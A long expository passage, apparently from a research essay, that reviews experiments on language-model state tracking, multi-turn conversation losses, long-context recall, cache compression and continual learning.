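A common test of wanted path dependence is to track objects as they swap places. Suppose five objects stand in places 1 to 5. If the objects in places 1 and 3 swap, and then those in places 3 and 5, the object that started in place 1 ends up in place 5. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in place 3. Mathematicians call this composing permutations. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that the problem is a hard case with five or more objects, because any other tracking problem in the same complexity class can be converted into it.

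Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, used this puzzle to test state-space models, an alternative to the transformer. A state-space model carries an internal state forward as it reads a sequence, much as older recurrent networks do, so people expected it to track changes better than a transformer. In the experiments, neither transformers nor two types of state-space model learned to compose permutations with a fixed number of layers, but a simple recurrent network learned to do so with one. The state-space models' rule for updating their state was too restricted for the task. With a small change to that rule, a state-space model also succeeded with one layer.

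The failure depends on the kind of change as well as the number of possibilities. Merrill and colleagues compared addition on a 60-position clock with the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Both problems have 60 elements, but the order of the steps matters only for the permutations. Uncertainty also makes tracking harder. According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a recurrent network can track five objects with a state of four numbers if every swap is certain. If the swaps are only probable, representing the possibilities exactly requires a probability for each of the 120 arrangements.

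Language models can also write down the positions after every swap, as with the ball under five cups. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) includes a version of the task that makes this harder by repeating the previous swap 90% of the time. The model has to keep its place in a long run of identical steps and then detect an abrupt change.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) tests more capable models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a task closer to H.M.'s card sorting. The group of tools that an agent should use changes from A to B, then to C, and finally back to A. In six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 returned to A almost completely, with A's share at 97% after the change. When C was new, its share was only 34%, because the model used C but added tools from other groups. GPT-5.5 also added other tools when C was new, but it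 returned to A less completely than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Six runs are few, and trying extra tools may be sensible when a rule is new.

### The file-lock task

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested whether a model can act on what it has tracked. The model manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It gives one command per turn for eight turns.

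The first message lists the state of every lock. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job reverses the lock on a random file and reports which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. If beta.log was unlocked at the start and the job has reversed its lock once, the file is now locked and moving it breaks the rule. The model can use a turn to check a file or work out the answer from the record, which always contains enough information.

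This is much easier than tracking five swapped objects, because the model only has to tell whether the number of reversals since a lock's last known state is odd or even. The theoretical limits on transformers therefore do not explain failures in such short episodes.

Mouseli and Moayedi tested two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They ran 500 episodes per condition with Qwen3-8B and 300 with Qwen3.5-9B. They also ran 300 longer episodes per condition with Qwen3-8B, each with 16 turns and seven reversals. The table shows what share of attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks.

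| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning before commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning each turn, then removed | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning each turn, only the short reply kept | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning each turn, all of it kept | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

Reasoning before each command made by far the largest difference. Keeping the earlier reasoning as well changed little in the eight-turn episodes. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B also completed the whole task in 76% of episodes, compared with 44% without it, so the models that reasoned were not just being cautious.

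Most errors without reasoning came from failing to apply the rule rather than from missing a change. In 106 of the 112 cases where Qwen3-8B broke the rule on a log file, the record showed that the file was locked, with no later reversal. The task therefore tests whether a model applies a rule as well as whether it tracks a situation, and reasoning seems to help with both.

### When a note goes out of date

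An experiment on single decisions shows more clearly why old reasoning could not replace new reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 saved episodes for each model in which an earlier reply correctly said that a file was unlocked. They then announced a reversal that locked the file. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B wrongly moved the locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when it could see its earlier replies, and in only 10 when it could not.

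With fresh reasoning and the same notes, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the job had already reversed that file's lock at least once, so the model may have confused the new announcement with an old one. When the researchers numbered the announcements and told the model that each was a separate event, these errors fell from 26 to 13 in a new set of runs. A harness could easily give events a clear order.

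Mouseli and Moayedi also took 400 saved decisions for each model and varied what appeared just before the command. The table shows how many of the model's attempts broke the rule.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
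| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The dots did not help, so the benefit depends on the content of the reasoning and not just its length. The accurate table is the most relevant to the dispute about notes, because it is in effect a perfect, up-to-date memory file. It lowered the share of attempts that broke the rule, but the models made so many more attempts that the number of violations hardly fell for one model and rose for the other. However, the models had to act on the table without reasoning, so this result is weak evidence of how well a reasoning model would use a good file.

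Wrong reasoning could also redirect a model. The researchers made 114 pairs of histories for Qwen3-8B that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning for the locked version, the model never moved the locked file. When they gave it the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though the record showed that the file was locked. This is a direct example of unwanted path dependence. If a harness carries a mistaken conclusion forward, the model may follow it and ignore the evidence.

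### Whether memory was really unnecessary

Mouseli and Moayedi use "memory" to mean the model's earlier reasoning, so the claim in the title *Computation, Not Memory* is narrower than it seems. Every condition kept the full record of events and commands, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could manage without a record. In the terms of the wider dispute, the models always had a working state in the context window, and the experiment compared ways of using it.

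The results support the narrower claim for Qwen3-8B in short episodes. Reasoning lowered its violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping earlier reasoning lowered it by another 0.5 points, which could be chance. The evidence for Qwen3.5-9B is weaker. Keeping earlier reasoning might have affected its violations up to 44% as much as generating reasoning did. It also raised the share of fully successful episodes by 12.7 points, mainly because the model locked the report more often.

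In the 16-turn episodes, keeping earlier reasoning visible reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also helped when the models could not reason afresh. In 400 saved decisions of this kind, Qwen3-8B broke the rule 21 times when it saw only its past commands and 5 times when it saw all its earlier reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B's violations fell from 39 to 5, although both models improved partly by attempting fewer moves. Even in short episodes, Qwen3-8B wrote less than half as much new reasoning per turn when it could see its earlier reasoning. A more accurate title would be "Mostly computation, while the record is short and complete". In jobs that last for months, the record is long and incomplete. Both models are also far less capable than the leading systems of 2026.

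### One instruction spread over several messages

In the file-lock task, events change the right answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied a case in which the history should make no difference. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces called shards. One was a problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until he is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his rate, his target and finally the melting.

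A model given only the rate and the target might answer three hours. Once it is also given the melting rate, it should change its answer to five hours, because the boy gains only 12 snowballs an hour. If it keeps its earlier calculation, it will get the problem wrong despite having all the facts.

The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. Models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the complete instruction at once. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 93 out of 100 on database queries with the whole instruction and 46 when it received the instruction in pieces. Models that received all the pieces together as one list scored about 95% as well as they did with the original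 text, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared the best runs with the worst. The best runs were only about 16% worse than with a complete instruction, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation happened to go. Removing deliberate randomness from the models' word choice did not fix this unreliability.

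Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong answers. Reasoning models did no better than others. Reasoning did help in the file-lock task, where the record always contains the answer and reasoning can extract it. Early in a split conversation, the answer does not yet exist, and longer replies add more assumptions to the transcript that can mislead the model later.

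One comparison isolates the effect of the earlier conversation fairly well. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91 when it received all the pieces in a single list, but 77 when it received the same list at the end of a split conversation, even though it had already had several chances to answer. In the conference version of the study, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) report that the final message also told the model its earlier solutions were wrong. The old replies apparently still hurt its performance despite this warning.

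The researchers advise users to have the model combine all their requirements into one instruction, then start a new conversation with that instruction. Losing a session, which Patel regards as a defect, is useful here. A system that wrote every session into its weights would need some other way to discard a bad one.

### Retests on later models

The original study tested models from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average drop of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The improvement from 39% to 33% is approximate because the original figure was a comparison with the complete instruction, while The Decoder describes a comparison with the single list of pieces.

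*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 627 split instructions and graded only the final answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. Newer models therefore seem to cope better, but the problem remains. These figures are not comparable with the 39% or the 33%, because Laban and colleagues gave credit for the best answer at any point in a conversation and expressed the loss as a percentage.

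Li and colleagues then tried to measure how much of the loss came from the models' own earlier replies. They replaced each of these replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovered roughly a seventh of the average loss. Persistent wrong guesses therefore seem to explain only part of the problem.

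However, the average is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most when models had to write commands for other software, and made results worse in programming, where earlier replies may contain useful work. A harness that deleted all of a model's old replies would therefore remove good work along with the mistakes.

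Li and colleagues also tested 237 conversations that had gone badly, replacing one reply at a time. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of that is probably luck, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and selected only conversations that had gone badly. When they repeated 60 of the strongest replacements twice, 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

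Searching outside documents doesn't remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), every search method improved the answers, but each still did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces than when it arrived all at once. Splitting a question can change which documents the search finds, so a system that depends on stored notes might retrieve the wrong notes before the model starts to reason.

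### What synthetic tasks leave out

The file-lock task includes a true, plainly worded statement of every change. At work, a change may be implicit, ambiguous or unmentioned, and no symbolic rule can recover the right answer from such a record. For example, a colleague might write that a client "wasn't thrilled" with a draft, and an assistant would have to decide whether this cancels last week's approval.

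The simulated users in the split conversations never change their minds, and they always eventually supply enough information. The researchers also wrote the pieces so their order would not matter. Their test therefore measures unwanted path dependence but not whether a model would correctly let a new request replace an old one. Laban suspects real losses are larger because real users do change their minds. Li and colleagues kept the user's messages fixed after altering the model's replies, although a real user might have responded differently.

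None of these tasks requires a model to improve over time, either. Each episode starts afresh, so a model could follow every change perfectly without improving from one episode to the next.

Real conversations are less artificial, but they make it harder to tell why a model's answers get worse. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses patients' real questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The earlier conversation may have misled the models, but the patients' later questions may also have been harder to answer.

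## Experiments on recalling and compressing a long record

The file-lock episodes and split conversations fitted easily into a context window. A record of six months' work may not fit, and even if it does, the model still has to find the right part and apply it correctly. A record too long to keep whole has to be compressed, and researchers have tried doing this in text, in the key-value cache and in the weights.

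### Six months of work in a key-value cache

The key-value cache holds a key and a value for every token in each layer. The network uses the keys to decide which earlier tokens matter for the current one, then reads the values of those tokens. Keys and values are lists of numbers, which the network splits between units called heads. Each token therefore adds this many bytes to the cache:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

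Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, the keys and values for each token take 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

A worker who reads, writes and thinks the equivalent of 10,000 tokens an hour would get through 10 million tokens in 1,000 working hours. The cache for these tokens would take up about 3.3 terabytes, over 20 times the 140 gigabytes that the model's weights need. The text itself would fit in about 20 megabytes, so nearly all of that space goes to keeping the record in a form that a transformer can use immediately.

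A long cache also slows the model down, because the network has to read the keys of all earlier tokens to produce each new one. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) measured how many tokens per second a Llama model with 8 billion weights could produce on one Nvidia H100 chip. The maximum fell 77-fold when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

Other attention designs change one or more terms in the formula. The table applies them to a model the size of Llama 3 70B.

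| Design | What changes | Cache for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original attention | Each of the 64 heads has its own keys and values | 26 TB |
| Grouped-query attention, as in Llama 3 | The 64 heads share 8 sets of keys and values | 3.3 TB |
| The same, with 8-bit numbers | Each number takes half the space | 1.6 TB |
| Sliding windows in five of every six layers | Only one layer in six keeps the whole text, and the rest keep about 8,000 tokens | 0.55 TB |
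| Latent attention, if it needs a tenth as many numbers | A shorter list stands in for the keys and values | 0.33 TB |
| Recurrent state | New tokens update a state of fixed size | No growth |

A developer can combine some of these savings, but every design except the last still needs more memory as the text gets longer. The sliding-window and recurrent designs also make exact recall worse.

Patel had already compared the cache with the weights in the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He divided the size of Llama 3 70B by the 15 trillion tokens it was trained on and got 0.07 bits per token. The cache uses 35 million times as much per token. Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called what a model knows from training a "hazy recollection" and compared the context window to working memory. He said that a model asked about a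 book from memory gives a roughly correct answer, but does much better when the full chapter is in its context window.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in what the model retains. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that training compresses the data so dramatically, because most tokens contain little information. The figure for the cache is also inflated, because the network computes 2.6 million bits of keys and values from a token that carries about 16 bits. Comparing those 16 bits with the 0.07 bits in the weights gives a ratio of roughly 200.

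### Finding a fact without matching words

In the usual test of recall, a model is given a long text with one sentence, called the needle, hidden in it, and has to answer a question about that sentence. If the question repeats words from the needle, the model can find the answer by matching them. *NoLiMa* (2025), a test by Modarressi and colleagues, removes most of this overlap. For example, the text might mention that a woman lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be who has been to Paris. The model has to connect the tower with Paris to find the right sentence.

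On this test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 97.0 with short texts and 64.7 with texts of 128,000 tokens. The model dates from 2025, so its score is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. More recent results come from small open models, which do much worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. Adjusting how the model represents word positions to suit the question raised these scores to 56.5% and 29.1%. The needle was in the model's window in both cases, so some of the loss came from how the model used that window.

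A model that answers wrongly may have missed the needle, or found it and reasoned badly. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to distinguish these cases by requiring the model to cite the needle as well as answer. Its texts have up to a million characters, and some contain a second needle that contradicts general knowledge, which tests whether the model follows the text or what it learned in training. Judging by their titles, this paper attributes the errors to retrieval, while *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) finds that long contexts hurt performance even when retrieval succeeds. Both problems could exist, and a harness that supplied only the relevant passages would reduce both, as long as its search found them.

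### Questions about many past conversations

A personal assistant has to answer from a history of separate sessions. *LongMemEval* (2024) tests five abilities that this requires, which the date-format example can illustrate:

- Extracting information: the assistant recalls that the user asked for day-first dates.
- Reasoning across sessions: it combines facts from several conversations, such as the costs of three trips.
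- Reasoning about time: it works out how long ago the user moved to Boston.
- Updating knowledge: it writes American dates after the move.
- Abstaining: it admits that the user never mentioned a preferred currency.

Updating is the clearest case in which path dependence is desirable. A search for "date format" may return both the old preference and the new one, and the assistant needs to identify which came later. Abstaining is difficult because a search that finds nothing may mean either that the user never mentioned the subject or that the search missed what they said.

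*LongMemEval* found that commercial assistants and long-context models both did substantially worse when they had to answer from a long history. Storing sessions in smaller pieces, adding extracted facts to the search index, and taking dates into account when searching all helped. These changes improve the harness without changing the model's weights, so they support the view that better external memory can fix part of the problem. The tests date from 2024, so they cannot show how well current assistants remember.

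### Learning rules that appear only in the context

A model that has found a client's instruction still has to follow it in complicated cases. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn new material well enough to work with it. Experts wrote 500 contexts, including the legal system of an invented country, a new programming language and the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks, and each task's context contains everything needed to solve it. Without the contexts, a model solved only 0.9% of the tasks, so general knowledge was almost no help.

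Ten leading models of 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks with the contexts supplied. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. Length can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the inputs average 10,400 tokens, a small part of these models' context windows. Longer inputs did lower scores, however, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved over 20 percentage points fewer tasks with the longest inputs than with the shortest.

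An answer passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which averages 16.6 items per task. If a model met each item independently 92% of the time, it would pass only about a quarter of the tasks. A model can therefore score low even when each answer meets most of its checklist. Such answers may still be useless at work, where omitting one safety step can ruin the whole job.

One task shows how a model can find the relevant rules without using them properly. A user wants to send hazardous goods by drone in gusting wind and demands a function that overrides the safety checks. The manual lists no such function, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it. But the plan it wrote instead left out the compulsory airspace request, the drone's number and its destination. It met two of the four requirements.

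Dou and colleagues classified the errors in failed answers, and a single answer could have more than one type. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the context and 61.5% misapplied something in it. Weaker models ignored the context more often, in up to 66.3% of failed answers, but the rate of misapplication was between 60% and 66% for every model. Stronger models seem to notice more of the relevant material without becoming much better at applying it.

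Scores also varied with the kind of learning required. All ten models solved over 29% of tasks about regulations, where they had to find and apply explicit provisions. They did worse at legal advice, which requires weighing evidence and judging a situation. They did worst, at 11.8% on average, when they had to infer a rule from experimental data or work within a simulated environment. This last category is closest to learning on the job, where people usually see a series of cases without being told the rule. The result gives some support to Patel's premise about tacit skill.

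*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) makes it less likely that the tasks were unclear. It traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or context, mostly to explicit statements, and found only 0.4% that a reader could not derive. Twelve existing methods for handling contexts still improved little on supplying the full text. *CLBench-V* (2026) extends the approach to charts, maps and other images. It tests finding evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge at separate levels, so researchers can see where a model fails.

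Dou and colleagues regard learning from context as an alternative to fine-tuning and continual learning, since it works immediately and cannot cause catastrophic forgetting. In their tests, models from 2025 often failed even when given the right text. The researchers did not train any model on the same contexts, so the results do not show whether changing the weights would have worked better. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

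### Summaries and trained caches

The simplest way to compress a record is to summarize it. After each stretch of work, a model reads the old summary s and the new material x and writes a new summary, s′ = g(s, x). This is difficult because the model must choose what to keep before it receives any questions about the record.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested summaries by GPT-4o on questions about medical records and research papers, using texts of around 100,000 tokens. They also tried cutting the text short and using DuoAttention, a method that removes less important parts of the cache. Quality sometimes began to fall when these methods had only halved the memory. In the tests of Qwen2.5-7B, LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens prompts by deleting words, lowered the NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 29.8%, and the score on an easier question-answering test from 86.4% to 56.2%.

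Eyuboglu and colleagues' own method uses training to produce a much smaller cache, which they call a cartridge. The model's weights stay frozen, and training changes only the keys and values in the small cache, Z:

1. The harness gives the model a piece of the text, c, of between 512 and 4,096 tokens, along with a general instruction such as to ask a question or write a summary.
2. The model holds a short conversation with itself about the piece.
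3. Training adjusts Z until the model with only Z predicts that conversation much as the model with c in its context does. This works like the self-distillation that Patel describes, except that Z changes instead of the weights.

In symbols, training minimises the sum of D(p(· | c, x_<i) ‖ p_Z(· | x_<i)) over all tokens x_i in the conversations. D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and x_<i is the conversation before x_i.

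Training on the conversations was essential. When the researchers trained a cache to predict the original text word for word, the model could recite the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but it answered other kinds of questions poorly. Cartridges trained on the conversations matched the quality of the full context while using 38.6 times less memory on average, with savings ranging from about 10-fold for medical records to 100-fold for research papers.

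The longest text was a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few speakers. It was almost four times as long as the context window of the model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. With a cartridge made from the whole book, the model translated Kalamang about as well as it did with a 60,000-token version that people had edited for the task, and much better than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book.

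At the average rate of compression, the 3.3 terabytes for six months of work would shrink to about 85 gigabytes. That is an extrapolation to a text 20 times longer and a much larger model, and nobody knows whether the quality would hold up. A cartridge also loses whatever the practice conversations don't cover, which is hard to predict.

Making a cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, whereas a model fills an ordinary cache just by reading the text. Cartridges therefore suit a manual or a textbook better than a client's file that changes every hour. A harness could keep today's events in the context window and train a new cartridge overnight, when the chips would otherwise be idle. It could also combine cartridges. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of cartridges, each trained on a different company's report, such as AMD's and Pepsi's, and the model could answer questions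 that needed both reports.

They also stored texts in the extra weights of LoRA adapters. As the adapters grew to about 1 gigabyte, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of similar size, it fell only to 54.3%. In this experiment, keeping new material outside the weights did less damage to what the model already knew.

### Why a fixed-size state cannot copy any text

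Recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba avoid the growing cache by updating a state of fixed size, s′ = u(s, x). Their memory use is the same after a million tokens as after ten, but every new token has to share the state with everything before it.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a limit on such systems with a task that anyone with the text in front of them could do. The system reads a string of L tokens from an alphabet of D, and then has to repeat it. There are D^L possible strings, but a state with |S| possible settings can distinguish at most |S| of them. If every string is equally likely, the chance of an error is therefore at least

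1 − |S| / D^L

A state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each can hold about 2,000 random tokens from an alphabet of 50,000. If a random string is longer, the system must usually fail to recall it, however good its update rule is. Ordinary text is easier to compress, so the state can hold more of it, but the length is still limited.

Transformers can copy because their cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by finding where the last few tokens occurred in the original and writing the token that followed them. This method fails only when the same short sequence occurs twice in the original.

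In practice, the recurrent models failed well before they reached this limit. The researchers trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million weights to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed only a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. In another experiment, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens. As the strings grew longer than that, the recurrent models' accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

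The researchers also gave pretrained language models a phone book to read and asked for one person's number. Pythia transformers did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though Mamba was better at predicting ordinary text. How well a model predicts text is therefore a poor guide to whether it can recall a detail. The models were small by current standards, and many newer designs combine a recurrent state with some attention.

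A fixed-size state could be enough for a task that needs only a few facts and a general sense of what happened. To recall exact wording, a system needs to keep a growing record somewhere, and storing it in a file takes the fewest resources.

### Weights that change while a model reads

Instead of a separate state, a network can use some of its own weights to store what it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, start with a network that sees only the previous token and has no memory of anything earlier. As it reads, it predicts each next token, compares the prediction with the real one and takes a training step:

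W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

This is the usual training step applied to W, the weights that change, where ℓ_t is the error in predicting token t. After several steps, traces of the earlier text in the weights influence the next prediction, even though that text is no longer in the network's input.

Updating after every token is slow and unstable, so the full method updates about once every thousand tokens. A sliding window keeps the last 8,000 tokens directly available. The method changes only some of the weights in the last quarter of the network and keeps others beside them fixed, to protect what the network learned in its original training.

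This works much better if the original training prepares the network for it. An outer loop chooses the starting weights W₀ so that the network predicts well after the updates, much as Dupoux and colleagues propose choosing a learner's starting point through a search over whole lives. In a small experiment, updating a network without this preparation was only slightly better than not updating it, while a prepared network did almost as well as one with full attention. A company therefore cannot expect much from turning on such updates in a model it trained in the usual way.

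Titans and Nested Learning, two designs from Google, belong to a related family. By Tandon and colleagues' account, these methods store pairs of keys and values in a small network g inside a layer. At each step they change its weights W to reduce

‖g(k; W) − v‖²

where k is the key and v the value. The small network then returns approximately the right value for a given key, without a cache that lists every pair. Eyuboglu and colleagues noted in June 2025 that designs of this kind had to be trained from scratch and had not yet proved themselves in large models. Tandon and colleagues did not test Google's designs themselves but another member of the family, TTT-KVB.

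Their largest models had 3 billion weights and read up to 128,000 tokens, far short of 10 million. At 128,000 tokens, their method predicted text slightly better than full attention and processed it 2.7 times faster. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, fell behind as the text grew longer. But training their method took 3.4 times as long as with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most training.

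The models did far worse when they had to find a number hidden in a long text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last row is a simple calculation of how much of the text an 8,000-token window covers.

| Method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Sliding windows in five of every six layers | 100 | 100 | 99 | 89 | 29 |
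| Sliding windows only | 100 | 43 | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Mamba 2 | 99 | 43 | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100 | 43 | 27 | 16 | 5 |
| TTT-KVB | 100 | 43 | 27 | 16 | 5 |
| Tandon and colleagues' method | 99 | 43 | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Share of the text inside the window | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 |

The last four methods all combine a compressed memory with a sliding window, yet they did no better than the window alone. Their scores roughly follow the share of the text that the window covers. The methods apparently found the number when it was in the last 8,000 tokens and kept almost no trace of it otherwise. Tandon and colleagues explain that their method leaves out details that seem irrelevant. A random number in a book is such a detail, and so is an invoice number that a client mentions once.

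Patel suggested that compression itself helps people to generalise. The network predicted better than full attention even before its first update, when it had not yet compressed anything, so its better predictions don't clearly support him. Tandon and colleagues think the starting weights do better because they only have to suit the next stretch of text, and later updates will adapt them to the rest. The comparison with sliding-window models is better evidence for compression. Those models, which had no updates, made the worst predictions at 128,000 tokens, so the updates must have kept something useful from text that had left the window.

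Updating the weights also slightly improved predictions in a model with full attention over 8,000 tokens. The two kinds of memory can therefore complement each other, with the weights holding the gist of a text and the cache its details. The weights can hold more when more of them are updated. In a 24-layer network, updating six layers was enough to keep up with full attention on longer texts, but updating one or three was not.

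### What remains after the session

A harness can save a summary or a cartridge for later sessions. Any later model can read the summary, but the cartridge is a set of numbers that works only with the weights of the model that produced it. When the developer releases a new version, someone has to train the cartridge again from the original text, which is a good reason to keep the 20 megabytes of text even if a system normally works from something smaller.

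A harness could save a recurrent state or a set of updated weights in the same way. In a test model with 760 million weights, Tandon and colleagues' method changes about 88 million, which would take up 176 megabytes per user at 16 bits each. In their experiments, however, the model began every text from the same starting weights, so nothing it learned from one text carried over to the next. They describe their method as continual learning, but their results do not show that a model would get better at a job from one week to the next.

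In an earlier experiment, a robot's control network learned from video while the robot worked. The robot improved much more when the network kept its updates than when the researchers reset it after each prediction.

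## Experiments on writing experience into a model's weights

That robot's network had only one task, but a language model that keeps its updates has to learn a client's habits without getting worse at chemistry, programming and everything else that depends on the same weights. Researchers who train models on new material therefore measure both what a model gains and what it loses.

### Why new training damages old abilities

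Catastrophic forgetting follows from the usual training step, θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ, x), because L measures the error only on the new example x. For example, suppose a network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights equal 1, has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. It then trains on a new example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 3. Because x₂ is zero, w₂ has no effect on the new error, so training changes only w₁, which rises from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but it gives 4 instead of 2 for the old input.

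The network had room for both examples, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would satisfy them. Training missed this solution because the new error didn't depend on the old answer. A large language model has billions of weights, but many of its abilities share them. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, regard this sharing as the fundamental problem. The older remedies they review include:

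- **Replay** mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight network, it would find the solution that satisfies both. Lin and colleagues consider replay inefficient, however, because the amount of old material keeps growing as a model gains experience.
- **Penalties** discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, adds (λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ_i*)² to the new error. Here θ_i* is a weight's old value, F_i is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight network, if the error is half the squared difference and λ and both importances are 1, training stops at w₁ = 2 and both answers are wrong by 1.
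- **Separate modules** leave the old weights alone and add new ones for each task, such as a LoRA adapter. Small modules limit how much a model can learn, and the system has to know which module to use.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

A network that trains on one task after another can also lose its plasticity, or ability to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, reports this for a wide range of networks and standard training methods. After enough tasks, deep networks learned no better than shallow ones. Many of their units had become inactive or similar to each other, so the networks had a less varied set of units to learn with.

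The researchers prevented this loss of plasticity with continual backpropagation, which trains a network in the usual way but keeps resetting a few little-used units to new random values. Networks trained this way kept their plasticity for as long as the researchers tested them. Without this method, the loss was often severe over many tasks but sometimes absent over a few, so an experiment that teaches a language model three or four skills may be too short to detect it.

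### Learning the same facts in context and in the weights

A model that learns new facts without forgetting old ones may still be unable to use the new facts flexibly. Models fine-tuned on the statement "B's mother is A" often cannot say who A's son is, but they answer easily when the statement is in their context window. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared these two ways of learning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of documents, and separately placed the same documents in the context window of a model they had not fine-tuned. One of the researchers is James McClelland, who helped develop the theory of complementary learning systems.

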